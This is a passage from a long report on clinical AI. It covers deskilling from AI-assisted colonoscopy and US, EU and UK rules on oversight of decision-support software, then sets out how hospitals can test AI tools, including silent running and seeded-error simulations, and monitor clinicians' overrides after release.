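Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster than before, while those with low rates did not. Three years is long enough for ordinary learning to affect the results, so this study has the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are, and the Norwegian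 trial does not change that conclusion.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

A before-and-after study can't detect never-skilling, because a trainee who has always used AI has no earlier unaided performance to measure. Her department has to compare her unaided work with a fixed standard or with earlier trainees' work. Never-skilling also needs a different remedy from skill loss. An experienced endoscopist who has stopped looking carefully may recover after a few weeks without the software, but someone who never learned to find a flat polyp needs to be taught.

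The Norwegian figures suggest that trainees also gain most from AI while they use it, which creates a dilemma about when to introduce it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees and early-career doctors first. Mori and colleagues want endoscopists to be competent at standard procedures before using AI, but they make no recommendation on when to introduce it during training because the evidence is too limited. The Norwegian trial doesn't settle the question, since its least experienced participants had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

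One small study supports introducing AI early in training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with AI and those who had trained conventionally, and reported better quality measures in the AI-trained group. But the study was retrospective and included only six people, so one gifted trainee could have made the difference.

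*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI can teach at the bedside, because reviewing each suggestion and confirming or overriding it reinforces diagnostic reasoning. This works only if trainees form their own view and later learn the correct diagnosis. A trainee who confirms a suggestion and never hears the biopsy result has only practised accepting suggestions, and may have learned an error if the suggestion was wrong.

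A cautious programme would have trainees reach a set standard without AI before they start using it. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, which suggests one possible threshold. Patients seen by trainees before that point would miss the benefit of AI, unless a supervisor watches the procedure or runs the software on a second screen that the trainee can't see.

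### Ways to keep the skill

Doctors have reason to preserve their unaided skill even if the AI is always available, because they have to judge its output. A doctor who can't recognise a polyp can't tell a correct mark from a light reflection, and she also has to find the polyps the software misses. Software downtime is a weaker reason. If the software is down for 1% of 10,000 colonoscopies, a six-percentage-point drop in detection during those procedures means six more patients with a missed adenoma.

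| Remedy | How it could help | What the evidence covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods without AI | Doctors keep practising the whole task | In Poland, alternating days did not prevent a drop; in Norway, no significant loss remained after removal | Patients miss any benefit of AI |
| Commit-first workflow | Doctors make an unaided judgement in every case | Diagnostic accuracy, but not retained skill | Time |
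| Unaided assessment | The department notices a loss and can act | Used to measure loss, not to prevent it | Time, and too few cases per person |

*Periods without AI* may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, endoscopists worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies after it was introduced, and the drop appeared in those procedures. If AI caused the drop, frequent days without it did not prevent it. Longer breaks might work better, but the Norwegian trial did not compare breaks of different lengths. Mori and colleagues suggest a period without AI mainly as a way to measure AI's effect on doctors' ability.

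In a *commit-first workflow*, doctors record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they keep practising and every patient still gets AI support. This suits mammograms and written cases, where the software can hold back its output, but not live colonoscopy, where it has to mark a polyp while the polyp is in view. *From Tool to Teammate* does not report whether physicians in its trial who answered first kept more of their own skill. Budzyń and colleagues list cognitive forcing among the remedies researchers should study.

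*Unaided assessment* requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI and another 820 after. Few endoscopists perform that many in a reasonable time, so a department can track its overall rate but not each doctor's. It can instead test individual doctors on stored video clips, some with known polyps and some with none. Twenty clips with polyps give more information about what a doctor misses than 20 ordinary patients, most of whom have no adenoma. But people may look harder in a test than at work, so a good score doesn't rule out lapses in attention during real procedures.

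These remedies work best together. An endoscopy unit could record its unaided detection rate for several months before switching the software on, then keep some weeks without AI and test every doctor on 40 clips twice a year. If the unaided rate falls, the unit should first check whether its patients or workload have changed. If they haven't, it can lengthen the periods without AI and retrain the doctors whose clip scores have dropped. Mori and colleagues would also consider removing the system if monitoring reveals unwanted effects. That decision is easier when the unit has a record of how well its doctors worked without the software.

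## Meeting legal and accreditation requirements

A hospital can decide how many weeks a year its endoscopists work without AI, but it has less freedom in other matters. US and European law sets conditions on how vendors design AI tools, and European law also sets conditions on who supervises the tools. Vendors and hospitals also use documents that are only advice or proposals, so it matters which ones are legally binding.

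| Rule | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| US law on which software is a medical device | Binding | Vendors |
| FDA's guidance on that law | Not binding | Vendors |
| US "model cards" for AI in certified health records | Binding, but removal proposed | Vendors of those records |
| US accreditation guidance on AI | Voluntary | Hospitals |
| EU duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | Binding | Vendors and hospitals |
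| EU human oversight duties for emergency triage | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Vendors and hospitals |
| EU human oversight duties for AI in medical devices | Binding from 2 August 2028 | Vendors and hospitals |

### Four criteria in US law

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which puts it under FDA's oversight. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software has to meet all four of the law's criteria to qualify:

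1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
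4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she decides about a patient.

FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It is not binding, and a vendor may satisfy the law in another way.

The first criterion excludes software that reads mammograms, X-rays or CT scans, though an exempt tool may use what a radiologist has written about an image. How often someone takes a measurement also matters. FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings also count as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration. FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements and gives examples instead of a cut-off.

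### What a clinician needs to review advice

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that vendors provide four kinds of information:

- *Purpose:* what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients.
- *Inputs:* which data it needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have.
- *Development and testing:* a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including any patient groups in which accuracy is unknown or varies widely.
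- *This patient:* the facts that bear on the recommendation, and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The first three can go in the documentation, but the last belongs in the output. FDA also thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as which of the patient's results matched which guideline criterion. It wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, with more detail available, much as Zhu and colleagues suggested for AICare. A vendor that keeps its algorithm secret still has to explain the basis of the software's advice.

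One of FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure by applying published practice guidelines to the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to understand the guidelines. The software identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's data match the criteria for each option, and indicates whether any expected input was missing. A doctor who disagrees with an option can trace it to the guideline and find the disputed step.

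A tool can fail this criterion even when the decision is not urgent. In another FDA example, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's findings and the patient's record. The vendor trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but did not adequately disclose the inputs, how the cases were distributed across sites and groups of women, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A clinician cannot judge from the size of the dataset whether the advice suits her patient, so FDA would regulate this tool as a device.

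Software built on an LLM can qualify too. An FDA official says it may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its advice (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript of a March 2026 town hall). Enabling that review is harder with an LLM than with the kidney tool, because an LLM's stated reasons may not show how it reached its answer. A vendor has a better case if each recommendation links to a dated guideline passage.

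The criterion depends on what the vendor intends the software to enable, not on how often clinicians check the advice. FDA's guidance says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but at the town hall FDA had no specific recommendations on what kind of test would be enough. A test using cases with seeded errors would be a good candidate.

### Why urgent advice fails

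FDA's examples of regulated software include a tool that analyses a patient's record to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. FDA says the tool does not meet the third or fourth criterion because it provides a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

FDA treats urgent advice differently because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its basis, and because automation bias increases when they have to act quickly. The law therefore relies on clinicians' review when they have time for it and on FDA oversight when they don't. Regulating a sepsis alert as a device doesn't give nurses more time at the bedside, so the hospital still has to decide who will respond to the alert and how.

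Urgency depends on the decision, not the ward. At the town hall, FDA said that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device, and that an alert may be exempt if it leaves enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is not exempt, but some other software that predicts harm within 24 hours can be, so vendors have no fixed time limit to design for.

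Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, criticises the evidence behind this policy in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. The firm points out that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, before smartphones were common, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work.

The criticism of the citation is fair, but FDA could have cited better evidence from health care, such as the 2011 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt or the pathology experiment on time pressure. FDA's first reason does not depend on research into bias. A nurse who has two minutes to act can't review the basis for the advice if it takes ten minutes to read.

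### When the software gives one answer

A list of treatment options, ranked or not, meets the third criterion if the software leaves the judgement to the professional. A single specific answer does not meet it, but as of 2026, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley calls this change a significant departure from the 2022 guidance, which insisted on more than one recommendation.

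This policy is called enforcement discretion. Cooley says that software that gives a single recommendation can count as exempt, but FDA says that such software fails the third criterion and that the agency will not enforce its requirements against it. The difference could matter to a hospital that depends on such a tool, because an agency can change its enforcement policy more easily than Congress can change the law.

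One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. FDA would regulate the same software if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The policy can also apply to a single risk score, where one score is clinically appropriate.

Enforcement discretion probably wouldn't cover the warfarin software's first screen, which gave only one of two reasonable options. The corrected screen listed both, which is closer to what the third criterion describes. Vendors have an incentive to decide that only one option is appropriate, so a hospital should ask for the clinical reasons behind that decision. It should also ask whether the vendor considers the tool exempt, a device under enforcement discretion, or a device marketed under the usual rules. FDA's device review does not cover exempt software, so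 the hospital has to do more of the checking itself.

### Model cards in health records

Another US federal rule, HTI-1, published in January 2024, requires vendors of certified electronic health records to give users a standard set of facts about each predictive model they supply. This "model card" covers what the model predicts, which patients and uses it is meant for, which uses to avoid, what data the developers trained it on, and how they tested its validity and fairness. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but US hospitals need certified records to avoid lower Medicare payments. The vendor does not have to fill in a card for a model that the hospital bought elsewhere.

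A model card can list groups the model is unsuitable for, such as children, but it does not replace patient-specific information on the screen. For example, it can't show a doctor that today's prediction uses a week-old blood result.

ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, now wants to remove the model card requirements completely. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarises the proposed rule, HTI-5, which would make this change as one of its revisions to seven certification criteria and remove 34 of the 60 criteria. ONC argues that the criteria it wants to remove or reduce cover well-established features, duplicate other requirements or impede innovation.

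In late August 2026, ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule, so the existing requirement stands until a final rule takes effect. A hospital that finds the cards useful can protect itself by requiring the same disclosures in its purchase contracts. FDA's recommendations cover some of the same facts, but they are not binding.

### What the US accreditor asks of hospitals

FDA's criteria and the model card rule are aimed at vendors. For hospitals, the main document is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the coalition has worked with health systems, technology companies and patient groups on good practice for AI. Following the guidance is voluntary, as is the certification that the Joint Commission plans to base on later playbooks. The guidance indicates what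 the certification is likely to cover, but the detailed requirements will depend on the playbooks.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI include education and training among the seven elements of their guidance. They warn that AI can develop faster than hospitals can train their staff, which may lead to improper use and harm to patients. They recommend continuing education in how to use the tools properly.

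The advice on monitoring starts before purchase. A hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool, how it assessed bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. Once the tool is in use, the hospital should:

- test its performance regularly and compare its outputs with known values
- check that it relies on up-to-date data
- track outcomes that matter for the tool's purpose
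- develop a dashboard
- report harm and persistent errors to its leadership and the vendor

The closer a tool is to decisions about patients, the more often the hospital should check it, so a sepsis alert would need more frequent checks than a tool for administrative paperwork. When they negotiate the contract, the hospital and vendor should discuss who will monitor the tool. They should also agree on how the vendor will tell the hospital about updates.

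The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also want hospitals to treat unsafe AI recommendations like other patient safety events and to report them confidentially to an independent organization. They prefer voluntary reporting because they fear regulation would hold back innovation. But if reporting is voluntary, hospitals may leave out the most embarrassing events.

### A right to disagree

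Neither FDA's criteria nor the model card rule gives nurses or doctors the right to refuse an AI's advice. FDA's fourth criterion concerns their ability to review the advice, but doesn't address whether their employer will let them act on their conclusions.

State law can add duties or protections. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients they use it. But a duty to review does not protect a clinician from discipline, and Melissa Beebe needed that protection when she thought a sepsis alert was wrong. Without a state law that provides it, a nurse depends on hospital policy or a union contract.

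### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on "providers", who develop an AI system, and "deployers", such as the hospitals that use it. Most of these duties apply to high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Emergency triage systems are high-risk because the Act lists them separately. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows how Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 changed the text.

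Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table's first column paraphrases what the overseer must be able to do under Article 14. The other columns suggest ways to achieve this and are not legal requirements.

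| The overseer can | On the screen | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits and detect faults | The output lists missing inputs and known weak points | Staff train on this tool before they use it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The clinician records her own view before the advice appears | Practice cases include wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | The label says "sepsis within 12 hours", not "sepsis risk" | Staff know how often an alert is right |
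| Disregard, override or reverse the output | "Reject" takes no longer than "Accept" | Nurses may refuse without asking permission |
| Stop the system safely | A stop control shows which tasks are unfinished | Someone on every shift may use it, and manual checks start at once |

The Act requires oversight to match the tool's risks, autonomy and context, so it does not specify how long a nurse should have for each alert. Its wording on automation bias is weak, because a hospital could argue that one training slide keeps staff "aware" of the bias. In the Pakistani trial, even 20 hours of training did not prevent errors.

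The requirement for authority is stronger. If a European hospital adopted the override rule from Beebe's hospital, its nurses would lack the authority to oversee the tool. The hospital could have the doctor oversee it instead, but she would have to be available whenever an alert appeared.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to:

- use the system according to its instructions, which have to state its accuracy and the oversight measures it needs
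- make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell staff and their representatives before it introduces the system

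Once these duties apply, reporting serious incidents will be compulsory in the EU, while the US accreditor asks only for voluntary reports. A hospital with a triage system will also have to tell patients that it uses AI to help make decisions about them. If the hospital is a public body or provides a public service, it will also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and describe how it will arrange human oversight.

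### Which date applies

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emergency triage systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A triage tool that is also a medical device could belong to both groups, and Article 113, which sets the dates, has no rule for that case. A hospital using such a tool would be prudent to prepare for the earlier date.

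A triage tool that scores how urgently each patient needs care probably can't be exempted from the Act's high-risk category. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve the result of a task a person has already completed. A vendor might claim this exemption for software that comments on a nurse's triage decision. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts the automated use of personal data to predict someone's health as profiling.

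According to Osborne Clarke's text, the duties apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The design requirements for medical devices could also become lighter. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. The Commission could therefore reduce what a vendor has to build under Article 14, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to provide competent staff with the authority to intervene.

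### A softer duty to train

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on "AI literacy", already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The 2026 amendment requires them only to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

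A hospital might now satisfy Article 4 by offering a suitable course, even if some staff learn little from it. But the change does not affect Article 26, so the people who oversee a triage or diagnostic tool must still have the necessary competence and training when the high-risk duties begin. A hospital that cuts its training to the minimum under the new Article 4 would have to rebuild it by 2027 or 2028.

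### UK safety standards

The NHS in England has long required hospitals to manage the clinical risks of the software they deploy. Its standard, DCB0160, is mandatory but not specific to AI. Hospitals must record how the software could harm patients and how they will control each hazard. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. A companion standard, DCB0129, puts similar duties on manufacturers. Hospitals can use the hazard record to treat reliance on AI as a safety problem. For the warfarin software, one entry could be "doctor accepts a wrong dose because it was calculated for the usual INR target". The control would be the line about the assumed target on the corrected screen.

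## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

The hazard record for the warfarin software relies on doctors noticing the line about the assumed INR target. The hospital can't know whether they will until it watches them use the screen. It can test a tool in five stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last. Before each stage, the people in charge should write down which result would stop the project, because after a year's work they will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

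| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability test | Whether users understand the screen and find the controls | How often they would accept wrong advice at work | Users still misread the output, or can't refuse it, after a redesign |
| Simulation with seeded errors | How much wrong advice clinicians catch and how much sound advice they reject | Behaviour on a busy shift, and how often the tool is wrong at this hospital | Clinicians decide worse with the tool than without it at its expected error rate |
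| Silent running | Accuracy, number of alerts and missing data for local patients | What clinicians will do with the output | Accuracy below the agreed minimum, or more alerts than staff can answer |
| Limited release | How clinicians use the tool in real care, and how long it takes them | Rare harms, and the behaviour of less willing users | Serious harm linked to the tool, or no better decisions by an agreed date |
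| Full release | Rare failures and changes over months | What would have happened without the tool, unless some wards still work without it | The tool meets one of the hospital's rules for suspension |

If a tool fails, the hospital can also change it and repeat the stage, as long as the standard stays the same. Testing can lead to improvements too. NYU Langone Health, a New York health system, studied its AI-written summaries of hospital stays and then linked every fact in them to the original clinical note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

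### Usability tests and simulation

In a usability test, the hospital gives a few real users a set of tasks and watches without helping. A doctor might have to say what the warfarin screen recommends, find out how old the INR is and refuse the dose. The group should include an agency nurse and a doctor who covers several wards at night, since the colleagues who chose the tool already know how it works.

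Testing with eight people is enough to find common problems. If 30% of users would misread a label, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight will misread it. A problem that affects 5% of users has only a 34% chance of appearing, so a test that finds no problems does not rule it out.

Simulation with seeded errors measures how often clinicians accept wrong advice. The same cases can serve for training, but to test the tool the hospital also needs clinicians who work through them without it. Suppose those clinicians choose the right dose in 80% of cases. With the tool, clinicians choose it in 88% of cases when the advice is sound and 50% when it is wrong. The tool then changes the share of right decisions by:

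change = share of sound advice × 8 points − share of wrong advice × 30 points

In the simulation, clinicians gain 8 points when the tool's advice is right and lose 30 when it is wrong. If one recommendation in 24 is wrong, they gain 6.4 points on average. If one in four is wrong, they lose 1.5 points on average and the project should stop. The break-even point is 21% wrong advice. The hospital has to measure how often the tool is wrong for its own patients by running it silently, with its advice hidden from clinicians.

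Clinicians will probably catch fewer errors at work than in a simulation. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center points out in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* that people in a simulation have an hour set aside and no pager going off. The hospital can add interruptions and a time limit, but participants still know it is a test.

### Silent running

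Paul Testa, NYU Langone's chief health informatics officer, told TechTarget that staff watch new tools run in the background "for months at a time" before clinicians see their output. Physicians and informatics specialists study the results with a team that runs quick comparisons of different designs. The health system then shows live alerts to a small group. For a tool that helps emergency doctors consider high-risk diagnoses, for example, physician leaders check whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant. The health system also uses the data in training, so staff learn how the tool behaves in their own hospital. This account comes from NYU Langone itself and doesn't show that the practice prevents harm.

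Silent running can take months because the hospital has to collect enough cases to estimate the tool's sensitivity. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day and 3.3% of them have sepsis, as in the Boston data. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 92 sepsis cases, which take four weeks to collect. An equally precise estimate for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients takes about nine months.

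A silent phase tests the hospital's data supply as well as the model. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of AI for surgical patients, lists real-time data availability, technical reliability and alert burden among the things it can test. A model that did well on complete past records may do badly when it has to run before the laboratory has reported half the results. A researcher quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, so a hospital can't rely on results from elsewhere to rule this problem out.

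Silent running is also the best time to measure accuracy, because clinicians can't react to alerts they don't see. Visible alerts can prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which may have made some of the second Epic model's alerts count as correct. They can also prompt treatment that keeps a patient from deteriorating, which makes a correct alert look false.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an English hospital trust used this method for software that ranks abnormal chest X-rays by urgency. Staff reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare the DCB0160 safety case.

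*AI as an intervention* argues that a silent trial can measure how a model behaves, but that a hospital needs a prospective trial to learn whether patients do better. Silent trials have no agreed international standard yet, but Project CANAIRI, the research collaboration behind the Adelaide announcement, is developing one.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what reviewers should do if the hidden tool flags a patient whom nobody is treating. Reviewers who look at outputs while patients are still on the ward must be free to phone the ward, even though these calls give the tool some influence on care during a silent trial.

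### Limited release and full release

In a limited release, some clinicians see the tool's output while others work without it. Mount Sinai in New York did this by showing alerts about deteriorating patients in some hospital units but not others. Patients in the units with alerts were more likely to get drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*. A hospital that copies this should choose the units at random, because otherwise differences between the units' patients could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

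The first users of a tool are often unusually willing to try it. NYU Langone starts with physician leaders, and Vanderbilt seats a "champion", a colleague who already knows the tool, beside the first users to answer questions. This help is good for patients, but it hides problems that will appear when the champion leaves. The hospital should therefore also test the tool on some ordinary shifts without extra help before judging the results.

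If the tool causes no serious harm in its first 300 uses, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. A lack of improvement is easier to detect but may have a cause that the hospital can fix. Penda's alerts made little difference in the first month, before engineers sped up the software and managers coached the officers. Agreeing on a deadline for improvement keeps a team from waiting indefinitely.

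For many tools, the limited release may be the first time anyone measures whether patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registrations and publications for every AI device that FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search may have missed studies that did not name the device, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the finding that few devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

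### Two teams with the same override rate

After release, the hospital can record how clinicians respond to each output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and acceptances among the evidence that human review produces. But a count of overrides doesn't show whether clinicians were right. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a team that overrides 100 may have caught every error or rejected 100 correct recommendations.

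| | Team A accepted | Team A overrode | Team B accepted | Team B overrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice (900) | 840 | 60 | 795 | 105 |
| Wrong advice (100) | 40 | 60 | 85 | 15 |
| All advice (1,000) | 880 | 120 | 880 | 120 |

Both teams override 12% of the AI's recommendations. Team A makes 100 errors, because it accepts 40 wrong recommendations and overrides 60 right ones. Team B makes 190 errors, because it accepts 85 wrong recommendations and overrides 105 right ones. The AI alone would make 100 errors.

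These totals are correct only if every override of wrong advice leads to a correct decision and every override of right advice leads to a wrong one. In practice, a doctor may replace one wrong dose with another, or replace the recommended antibiotic with one that works equally well. If 20 of Team A's 60 overrides of wrong advice led to a different mistake, the team would make 120 errors.

Team B's overrides were little better than chance. Its members caught 15 wrong recommendations in 120 overrides, and overriding 120 at random would have caught 12 on average. Under the same assumption, a team makes fewer errors than the AI alone only if more than half of its overrides reject wrong advice. Exactly half of Team A's did, so it made as many errors as the AI. Patients may still be safer with Team A if it caught dangerous doses and the advice it wrongly refused was mostly routine reminders.

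A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Testa told TechTarget that NYU Langone's clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how much each factor had contributed. That is good news if the alerts were right, but dismissals would also have fallen if the display had persuaded clinicians to accept wrong alerts.

### How many seeded cases a test needs

To find out which team it has, a hospital can use seeded errors. The number of independent cases it needs is:

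n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

To estimate the share of errors that clinicians miss, a hospital needs 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E² seeded cases, where p is that share, E is the acceptable margin either way, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If clinicians miss about half of the errors, the hospital needs about 96 cases to know the rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 384 to know it to within 5. To show that a new screen lowers the miss rate from 50% to 35%, it needs about 170 cases for each screen.

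Sixteen clinicians with six seeded errors each would supply 96 cases, but those cases are not independent. A careful clinician catches most of her six and a hurried one misses most of his, so the sixth answer adds less information than the first. To allow for this, the hospital multiplies the number of cases by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of seeded cases per clinician and r measures how alike one clinician's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (all caught or all missed). With six cases each and an r of 0.2, the multiplier is 2, so the hospital needs 192 cases from 32 clinicians. If r were 1, six cases would be worth no more than one, and it would need 96 clinicians.

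The errors also have to vary between clinicians. If all 32 clinicians see the same six errors, the hospital learns only how well they catch those six, and one very obvious or very subtle error could distort the result.

### What to monitor in live care

Staff, patients and the tool itself all change after release. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it, for example because of new devices, coding systems or clinical practices. Someone has to notice these changes, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool. It also says the hospital should keep its own record of the version in use. A former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia told Pulse+IT that when technical, operational and clinical leaders share responsibility, uncertainty about who is in charge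 becomes a clinical risk in itself.

| What to monitor | Warning sign | What it suggests | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of accepted advice | More of it is wrong | The tool has got worse, or clinicians check less | Clinical owner |
| Sample of overridden advice | Most of it was right | Clinicians distrust the tool | Clinical owner and trainers |
| Time spent | Median time per alert falls from 40 seconds to 5 | Staff dismiss or accept alerts unread | Ward manager, who can ask for fewer alerts |
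| Differences between staff | Night staff accept more wrong advice than day staff | Too little time, training or support | Ward manager |
| Differences between patient groups | The tool misses more cases in one group | It suits that group badly, or their records lack data | Clinical owner and vendor |
| Input failures | Records without a blood pressure double overnight | A broken connection or a changed form | On-call engineer, the same day |
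| Updates | Advice changes for stored test cases | A correction or a new fault | Clinical owner, before staff use the new version |
| Patient outcomes | More deaths, bleeds or unplanned transfers to intensive care | Harm from the tool, sicker patients or another change in care | Medical director |

Audited samples matter most, because without them the hospital can't fill in the table of right and wrong advice. The AI can bias auditors too. For AI-written notes, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one in 20 before they read the AI's. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a proposed method for auditing clinical AI, has reviewers judge the original error before they see the model's correction, and sends a random 10% of the remaining items to a senior reviewer. In a pilot, all ten reviewers also rated the same 50 errors to measure how far they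 agreed. If a hospital's auditors disagree, it has to settle what counts as wrong advice before it blames the tool or its users.

The hospital should sample accepted and overridden advice separately, then correct for the different sampling rates. Suppose it audits 60 of Team A's 120 overrides and 60 of its 880 acceptances, and on average finds 30 wrong recommendations among the overrides and fewer than three among the acceptances. From these raw counts, it might conclude that Team A catches 92% of wrong advice, though the true figure is 60%. Because the hospital audited half the overrides but only about one in 15 acceptances, each wrong recommendation it finds represents two among the overrides and about 15 among the acceptances. Even the corrected estimate is rough because the sample contains so few wrong acceptances, so auditors should spend most of their time on accepted advice.

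Disagreements between clinicians and the software are easier to collect. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust built a checklist for future AI projects, based partly on cases where clinicians and its fracture software disagreed. The Australian official who spoke to Pulse+IT called feedback from clinicians' overrides one of her service's most valuable safeguards. But a hospital that studied only overrides would see just 15 of the 100 wrong recommendations that Team B received.

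An average can hide differences between groups. If the tool's error rate rises from 4% to 12% in a group that makes up 5% of patients, the overall rate rises to only 4.4%. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that the same can happen with one hospital or one generation of equipment. The logs therefore have to record the patient group, ward and device, as well as the tool's output and the clinician's response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists incomplete logs and a lack of clinical detail among the ways such monitoring fails.

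Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* describes AEGIS, a framework for handling updates that researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden developed. Under AEGIS, a new version can be approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review or rejected. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so a weak update isn't confused with a failing current model. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes accuracy measures that hospitals can use both before and after release. A hospital that keeps the same measure throughout can compare this month's figure with the one from silent running.

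Patient outcomes change slowly and have many causes, so the hospital should also track the steps between an AI output and the outcome. A correct alert about heart disease doesn't help the patient if nobody books the ultrasound. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends checking whether outputs reach the right professional and whether alerts lead to completed follow-up.

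Measures of adoption can't replace this testing and monitoring. Mayo Clinic reviews new tools after 90 days, looking at how often clinicians return to them, what clinicians say about them and which problems they report to the IT desk. A clinician who accepts every recommendation would score well on the first of these measures.

### When a bad month means something

Monitoring figures vary by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 when measured in each quarter of that period. A hospital that saw only the 0.66 result might have switched the model off.

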